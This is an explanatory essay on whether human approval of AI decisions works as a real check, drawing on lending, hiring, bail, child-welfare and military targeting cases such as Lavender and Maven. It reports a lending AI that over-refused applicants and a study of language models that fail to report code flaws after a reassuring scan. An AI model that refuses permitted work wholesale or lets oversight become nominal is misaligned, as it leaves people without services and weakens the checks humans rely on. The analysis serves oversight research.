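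Loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the system rejected so many applicants that the lender's growth suffered, so the lender brought back human judgement. It had to hire new people to do this, which YouTube did not when it brought back human moderators in 2020. Officers now see the AI's recommendation, interview the applicant for about half an hour and make the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI had advised against 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

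These officers have real authority, but it isn't clear that they use it well. On average, their decisions earned less profit than following the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, though they did better than the AI in 52% of cases. They added more value when they recorded soft information, such as whether relatives would support the borrower. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also added less late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due, and in the half hour before dinner. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how much officers saved by refusing loans that the AI recommended.

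Instructions also seem to matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Employers discourage such questioning when they penalise overrides.

### When calculating a score counts as deciding

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

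The word "solely" lets scoring agencies and lenders both deny making an automated decision, much as Workday and its customers do. The agency can say that it only calculates a number, and the lender can say that its employee made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed credit scoring in December 2023 in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it worked, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

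The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was clearly automated, and its effect on applicants was significant because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank would owe them one it couldn't give because it didn't know how the score worked.

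The Court considered what determines the outcome rather than who has formal authority, but it didn't define "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that a bank draws strongly on the score, because the bank's officers, like the agreeing official at the hiring agency, may be reading every file and finding the score right. A more informative test would be whether the bank ever lent to applicants whose files contained strong evidence against the score. The ruling also leaves the exceptions in place, so it doesn't ban scoring. The Court doubted that German law provided a valid exception but left that question to the German court.

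An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

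From such an explanation, the woman with 619 might learn that her score would have been 640 if she hadn't missed one payment in March. That would help her correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. She wouldn't learn whether anyone at the bank would have considered why she missed the payment, because the agency can explain only its own part of the process.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then rely on the contract exception without showing that human underwriting was impractical. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention, but a person would become involved only if they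 did so after the software had refused them.

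## When human approval works as a check and when it does not

A person who reviews a refused loan affects the outcome only if they would sometimes decide differently and can overturn the refusal. If either condition is missing, their approval is only nominal review.

Human approval can fail as a check because the approver cannot change the result, or because she could but does not. A hiring manager with one button for a whole batch of applications cannot change an individual result, and anyone can see this from the screen. A loan officer with the full file, half an hour and permission to refuse can change the result, so whether her approval is a real check depends on what she does. Researchers have run many experiments on people in her position, with conflicting findings. Some people accept software's mistakes that they could have caught, and others ignore software that is better at the job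 than they are.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the software didn't flag. Suppose a lender's software checks payslips for signs of forgery. If it marks a genuine payslip as forged and the loan officer refuses the loan, she makes an error of commission. If it passes a forged payslip and she doesn't look at it because there was no warning, she makes an error of omission.

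Omissions are harder to study because nothing happens when someone makes one. Experimenters usually show people a recommendation and count how many accept it, which measures only errors of commission.

Bias means relying on the software more than its accuracy and the evidence in the file justify. A mistaken approval is not always a sign of bias. If the software's advice is right 99% of the time and nothing in the file contradicts it, an officer who follows it will be wrong in 1% of cases without acting unreasonably.

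Both errors seem to come from how people divide their attention. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they are under mental strain. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

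### What an override rate can show

An override rate combines three unknowns, which is why the two hiring managers who both overrode 3.6% of recommendations could have such different amounts of control. If a share $e$ of recommendations is wrong, and a reviewer overrides a share $h$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the right ones, her override rate is

$$o = e\,h + (1-e)\,f.$$

A manager can't tell from an override rate alone how many errors a reviewer caught. Suppose the reviewer overrides 20 of 1,000 recommendations, or 2%. Perhaps only 20 were wrong and she caught them all. Perhaps 50 were wrong and she caught 20 of them. Or she may have picked 20 files at random, in which case she probably caught about one of the 50.

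To tell these apart, the manager needs to know $h$ and $f$ separately. One way is to plant recommendations known to be wrong. A reviewer who catches all of 10 planted errors probably catches at least 74% of similar ones (at 95% confidence), and a reviewer who catches all of 60 probably catches at least 95%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. They also have to include problems the software fails to flag, since otherwise the test covers only errors of commission. Some of the test files should carry correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

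The other way is to have people record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. If loan officers agree with the software on 80% of files when they judge first and 98% when they see its answer first, its answer is changing their decision in at least 18% of files. This measures how much the software influences officers, but not whether that influence is good. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that deciding first also makes people less likely to over-rely on the software. A lender that wants to know how its officers normally behave should therefore compare two separate groups, one that judges first and one that sees the software's answer first.

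### Why checking stops as a system improves

It can be sensible for a reviewer to defer to good software. Suppose that checking a case costs 2 dollars, a missed error costs 100 dollars, and checking always catches errors. If a share $p$ of the recommendations is wrong, leaving a case unchecked costs $100p$ dollars on average. A reviewer who wants to minimize the total cost will therefore check only if $100p > 2$, or when the error rate is above 2%.

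| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer check? | Yes | No |
| Cost of checking, per case | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of missed errors, per case | 0 | 1 |
| Total cost, per case | 2 | 1 |
| Errors that get through, per 10,000 cases | 0 | 100 |

More errors reached the public after the system got better, but by the model's measure this is an improvement. The 100 errors cost 10,000 in total, while the checking needed to prevent them would cost 20,000. Anyone who thinks the reviewer should keep checking has to argue that one of these numbers is wrong, for instance that a wrongful refusal costs far more than 100.

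The reviewer's policy becomes dangerous when she doesn't know the error rate. It was 1% when she stopped checking. If the vendor then updates the software and the rate rises to 8%, each unchecked case costs 8 on average, four times as much as a check. She would start checking again if she knew about the rise, but she used to learn the error rate by checking. A small sample is enough to reveal the change. If she checks one case in 20, at an average cost of 0.1 per case, she will look at 500 of the next 10,000 cases and find about 40 errors instead of the 5 she expected.

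Relying on human approval is also dangerous when someone other than the reviewer bears most of the loss. Suppose the applicant loses 100 from a missed error, while the reviewer loses only 10, perhaps through an awkward conversation. If each check takes effort she values at 2, she will check only when the error rate is above 20%. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, she skips the check and saves herself 2 per case, while applicants lose an average of 5.

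If the reviewer finds only half of the errors when she really checks, a check is worth half as much, and the error rate at which she starts checking doubles to 4%. Someone who hasn't opened a file for two years may well have become that much worse at finding errors, so a 3% error rate that would once have led her to check no longer does.

An average error rate can also hide a group of risky cases. If one case in ten is unusual, a system with a 1% error rate might be wrong in 0.5% of ordinary cases and 5.5% of unusual ones. Checking only the unusual cases lowers the total cost to 0.65 per case, which is less than the cost of checking everything or checking nothing. This works only if the reviewer can recognise an unusual case without opening it.

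### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, analysed a more general version of this model and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. In his model, software gives a signal of varying strength, and a person makes the effort to look closer only when the signal leaves enough doubt. More precise software leaves less doubt, so people look closer less often, and the decisions that people and software make together can get worse.

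Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, purely on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from data on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to get either no help or recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback.

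| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

The quality of the AI had a large and clear effect on time. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also spent longer than recruiters with no AI, which the model doesn't predict. Perhaps comparing your own view with a recommendation you half trust takes longer than only forming a view.

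The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The one-point gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The weaker AI's advantage reaches borderline significance only on a 10-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence. The experiment has nevertheless become a standard warning about good AI. Recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those with none, but Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they did worse, a claim Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

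Collins's more serious objection is that the 85% AI would have scored 85% without the recruiters, whose overrides brought the score down to 74%. If anything, he writes, they deferred to it too little. The figures in the table imply that out of 100 recommendations from this AI, 15 were wrong and recruiters corrected about 8 of those, but they also rejected about 18 of the 85 that were right. These numbers are rough, because the same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters corrected nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15% of its advice.

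The override rate, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how good oversight is. Overriding also gets harder to do well as software improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong recommendations and rejects only 2% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she corrects 45 errors and introduces 19. If only 10 are wrong, she corrects 9 and introduces about 20.

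Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who takes a closer look is always right, so in the model distrusting the software can never hurt. His recruiters, however, were right only 72% of the time on their own. Most of the benefit from the weaker AI came from experienced recruiters, but with the near-perfect AI they did worse than inexperienced ones because they kept disagreeing with it.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions for the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage (one had performed "very well", the other "well"), so it isn't clear what the recruiters were responding to. He is more optimistic about the time result.

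### Résumé screeners and biased recommendations

Dell'Acqua's recruiters disagreed with the software too often, but participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) hardly disagreed at all. The study analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the résumés of these four were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so in practice participants were choosing which of the other four to leave out.

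Without any recommendations, participants chose both white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time, about the rate expected from people with no racial preference. When the AI recommended only the white candidates, they did so 90% of the time. When it recommended only the other candidates, they did so 9% of the time. When the AI was given the milder bias that the researchers had measured in real language models, it favoured white candidates for high-status jobs in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

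Even participants who considered the recommendations poor shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand shifted some choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Someone who sees four equally good candidates has no reason to reject the two that the software suggests, so the 90% figure need not mean blind obedience. Each choice is defensible on its own, and the discrimination appears only when someone adds up the choices. No participant saw more than four scenarios. A careful reviewer who opens every file can therefore fail to stop a biased system, because no single file contains an error to catch. Planted errors wouldn't reveal the problem either, unless the employer also compared selection rates across groups.

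The participants were online volunteers, and many had little or no hiring experience. Professional recruiters might have firmer preferences. But one minute per résumé isn't unusually fast for this kind of work, and the professionals in Dell'Acqua's study took half as long.

### Aircraft, tissue samples and air strikes

People with a moderate knowledge of AI seem more likely to change a decision on its advice than people who know less or more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look. They then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In rounds with AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched 20%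 of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most background 16%. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

However, a switch isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was right or wrong at random. In practice rounds with no time pressure, the average participant identified 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a system that has supposedly "undergone extensive testing". The curve shows who is open to advice from an AI, and automation bias is only part of that openness.

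The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring the bias itself. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the cadets being better at the task. Training is a plausible reason, but the surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets could earn a little course credit for taking part.

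Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who kept their first answer because it was already right. The number of trials roughly matches a count of every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice agreed with the participant. If half of the advice was correct, 45% of all trials would mean that only one person in ten switched towards a correct answer, while nearly one in five switched towards a wrong one. More likely, most people who got correct advice already had the right answer.

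In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this measure. The 38 harmful changes were 7% of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among cases where the AI contradicted a correct answer, because many of the 560 involved no wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger.

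In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the program than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detail about the evidence closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to machines. He complains that legal scholars often assume this bias without evidence, though he stresses the limits of a single study.

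This is a fair challenge to the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But the experiment compared trust in two sources, and people can trust software less than a colleague without checking what either proposes. Suppose officers approve 70% of the strikes an analyst proposes and 60% of those a program proposes. To know whether they work as a check, we would still have to find out whether the 40% they refuse from the program are its mistakes. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The concern is reasonable, given press reports of officers approving real targets within seconds.

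### Judges and social workers who overrule the software

Wrongly rejecting a system's advice can be as deadly as wrongly accepting it. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame the practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting an identification by the ship's computer that Kahn and colleagues describe as correct.

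The general tendency to reject useful software is called algorithm aversion. In the standard reference, a 2015 paper that Dell'Acqua cites, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People may do so even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative. In 2018 the same researchers found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. That fits the lending experiment in which a slider for adjusting credit limits improved results.

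Courts provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory. In many American states, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score that predicts the risk of release. Kentucky made these risk assessments mandatory, and in the following months the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," the law professor Megan Stevenson, whose 2018 study reported these figures, told The Intercept (2020).

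This is close to authority drift in reverse. The state had tried to give the software more influence, and judges gradually took it back without anyone repealing the policy. The case shows that the erosion of human influence isn't inevitable, at least where the people involved are powerful, have long-standing habits and can ignore the software with few consequences. It is less clear that defendants were better off, since the judges' old habits meant requiring bail from more of them.

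Recommendations can still sway individual cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. According to *Who decides* (McKay, 2025), the risk predictions themselves hadn't changed, so judges weren't responding to new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, they can point out that the official tool recommended release. In the checking model, this reduces the personal consequences of an error for the reviewer, although here it may have freed some judges to make a decision they already thought was right.

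It is hard to measure how good judges' overrides are, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to get around this problem. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

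The study doesn't justify banning overrides or trusting them in general. A ban would probably improve most judges' decisions, but it would also lose the judgement of the few whose overrides help. A judge may also have reasons that a measure of accuracy leaves out. Releasing a single parent whom the algorithm rates as risky might count as a mistake in the data and still be the right decision. But such reasons are unlikely to explain most overrides.

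Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a program that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compares these with the scores the program should have shown and finds that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

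That resembles a planted-error test, except that the errors were accidental. It is better evidence than an experiment on volunteers, because the workers were doing their real jobs and didn't know anything was wrong. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that after the program was introduced, a larger share of the families workers chose to investigate went on to receive services. The increase could have other causes, but it doesn't look like blind deference. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, criticises other researchers for assuming, with no empirical basis, that officials rely on such tools uncritically.

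### What decides which pattern appears

How well human approval works as a check depends largely on whether the reviewer knows something relevant that the software doesn't. A child welfare worker who has heard a caller describe a frightening situation can see at once that a score of 3 looks wrong. Wilson's participants had only the résumés, which gave them no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Judges see things the algorithm can't, such as how a defendant behaves in court, but for most of them this extra information seems to have been no help, or even a distraction. Extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome, and reviewers can't easily find out whether it does if they never learn how past overrides turned out.

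It also matters how easy the AI's answer is to check. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can make people rely on it more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A loan officer can quickly confirm that an applicant missed three payments, but not that "the applicant's overall profile indicates elevated risk".

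Language models may make this worse, since they can produce a fluent justification for almost any recommendation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that such explanations make the advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A reviewer with the same false sense of understanding would sincerely report having checked the recommendation.

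Organisations can also give the checking itself to a language model, which has no deadlines or career pressures but may still defer too much. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models that audit code for security flaws are less likely to report a flaw when another program's scan gives a reassuring result. Failing to report a flaw for this reason would be the machine version of an error of omission. The paper tries remedies from research on people, such as having the model commit to an answer before it sees the scan.

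Incentives affect how often people follow advice, but don't necessarily help them recognise when it is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the software more often on decisions that voters might punish, without making them noticeably better at their job. Employers that penalise overrides, or demand a minimum number of them, should likewise expect to change how often staff follow advice without noticeably improving their decisions.

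The software's record also matters. People become reluctant to rely on a system when they see it make mistakes, and they stop checking it after a long run without any. This suggests that people will resist a new tool and defer to it once it has proved itself. People may have gone through both stages with the loan and moderation systems whose decisions they now approve without much thought. Kentucky's judges, however, followed their tool at first and then drifted back to their habits.

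The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An employer therefore can't rely on a general estimate of how much people defer to machines. A recruiter with 20 files in the morning might sensibly override a weak program, then by late afternoon approve everything a better program recommends. Her approvals would look the same in the records both times.

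## Automated support in military targeting

Armed forces choose targets much as employers choose whom to interview. They collect data on many places and people, narrow these down, rank what is left and ask someone to approve the result. Mistakes are harder to remedy than in hiring because nobody can undo an air strike. Outsiders rarely see the records, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials whose accounts partly conflict.

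### From surveillance to strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes how targeting works at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Other staff turn the results into a war plan and then into orders for individual units.

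Broken into seven steps, the process includes all the functions of the hiring pipeline:

| Step | What happens | Function in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones and intercepted messages supply data | Filtering, if software picks what analysts see |
| Identification | An analyst or a program labels a building, vehicle or person | Recommendation, because later staff work from the label |
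| Nomination | The site or person joins a list of proposed targets | Ranking by importance |
| Vetting | Staff check the intelligence and the no-strike list | Filtering, and a first approval |
| Weapon pairing | A specialist or a program proposes a weapon and a unit | Recommendation |
| Approval | A commander decides, with legal advice | Final approval |
| Strike | A unit attacks, and analysts assess the damage | Action |

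The commander has formal authority at the approval step but chooses among targets that other people and programs have selected and described. The label in the database also works somewhat like a default, since a building that an analyst once marked as military keeps that label until somebody changes the entry.

Some targets go through these steps in minutes and others over many years. Fixed sites such as bases are usually "deliberate" targets, which planners select in advance and may keep on a list for decades. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the US military has mostly designed its AI to find unknown or moving targets.

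### Vincennes and Patriot

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The accident is often cited as a warning about automated weapons, but accounts of the crew's mistake differ. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the ship's combat system showed the plane with the icon of a fighter jet, and that the crew trusted the icon although other data contradicted it. In the account by Kahn and colleagues, the crew instead rejected a correct identification. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In both Crootof's account and that of Kahn and colleagues, the crew had information that should have stopped them and misjudged it under pressure. The case is therefore weak evidence about deference to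 machines, though it is good evidence about stress.

Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blamed the system's automated settings. On a fully automatic setting, the system fires unless the operator stops it.

### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine with the Israeli site Local Call, cites six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who described a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for other people who shared them. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets, most of them low-ranking.

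According to the officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For junior suspects, officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill, but they checked the identification only by confirming that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer, B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" and spent about 20 seconds on each target.

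At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list weren't militants. By the officers' account, the check could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake but not a man, so the review of men was nominal.

The 10% error rate is also less reliable than it sounds. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 7% to 13%. More importantly, the rate depends on the score at which someone becomes a target, and B. said officers lowered this threshold on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants, and lowering it adds 5,000 people, of whom 60% are militants. Without any change to the program, the number of mistakes triples from 1,000 to 3,000 and the error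 rate rises from 10% to 20%.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the program would have learned to treat some civilians' patterns of communication as suspicious.

One officer defended the lack of checking by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower. Reviewers reason this way when checking takes their own time but errors harm other people. Commanders kept control of some of the most important choices. They decided how broadly to define a Hamas operative, and two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

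The Israeli military rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

Some of this disagreement may be between what the rules required and what officers did. The denial about prediction is harder to accept, because +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Still, six officers may not represent every unit. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully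 verify the claims without access to the military's systems.

### Project Maven, from drone video to strike plans

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort through drone video. The software labelled objects and picked out possible militant hideouts (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Google, the first big contractor, withdrew in 2018 because its employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over.

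Palantir gradually extended the software into what is now the Maven Smart System. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications on a single screen, where commanders used to consult eight or nine systems. It can list possible targets by type, rank them by importance and propose a unit, a weapon and a line of attack. After a strike it can use the damage reports to draw up a new list, all within minutes. So Maven went from helping people gather information to analysing it and proposing decisions. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

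Accounts differ on what the language models inside Maven do. Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate other models and doesn't recommend targets directly, and Albergotti mentions only that it scans and summarises documents. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that US forces attacked within 96 hours.

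How much control people keep depends partly on what the model does. If it summarises files on targets that people have already chosen, a bad summary can mislead them, but they still know what they meant to hit and why. If it proposes the targets, the reviewers may be the first people to consider whether there is any reason to hit them.

Little data on Maven's accuracy is public. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures from 2024 suggested that Maven recognised about 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. AI has improved so much since then that these figures are probably a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026.

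The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days. In March the Pentagon moved to make Maven a "program of record", a status that secures long-term funding.

### How much time a reviewer has

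If $R$ reviewers each work $h$ hours and share $N$ targets equally, each target gets

$$t = \frac{60\,R\,h}{N} \text{ minutes}.$$

The table uses $N = 1{,}000$, from the reports of the first day. The staff numbers and hours are assumptions, and so is the idea that reviewers do nothing else and take no breaks.

| Assumed reviewers | Assumed hours each | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 commander | 12 | 43 seconds |
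| 5 lawyers | 12 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 analysts | 12 | 14 minutes |
| 20 analysts who start ten days early | 120 | 2.4 hours |

The last row shows why dividing a day by 1,000 can understate the time available to check each target. Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets long before, so the opening strikes may have had more review time than later ones. If US forces accounted for all 1,000, the other 12,000 came over the next 37 days, or about 324 a day. Twenty analysts splitting these on 12-hour shifts would have 44 minutes for each. Woodcock and Dorsey mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the same 20 analysts would have 72 seconds for each.

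Faster software doesn't have to reduce the time for judgement. Suppose an analyst needs 50 minutes to assemble the information on a target and 10 minutes to judge it, so that 100 hours of work covers 100 targets. If software cuts assembly to 2 minutes, the commander could use the same 100 hours to cover 100 targets with 58 minutes of judgement each, 500 targets with 10 minutes each, or 1,000 targets with 4 minutes each. Whoever sets the number of targets therefore decides how much of the saved time goes into checking, even if they think they are only setting the pace of the war.

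Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the pace in Iran left operators an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. B. said that officers in Gaza were under constant pressure to bring more targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Within a week, the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). More than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration still hadn't directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

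Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults. Crootof and Defense One put the total at 175. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In November, O'Connor gave 156, including 120 children.

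The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

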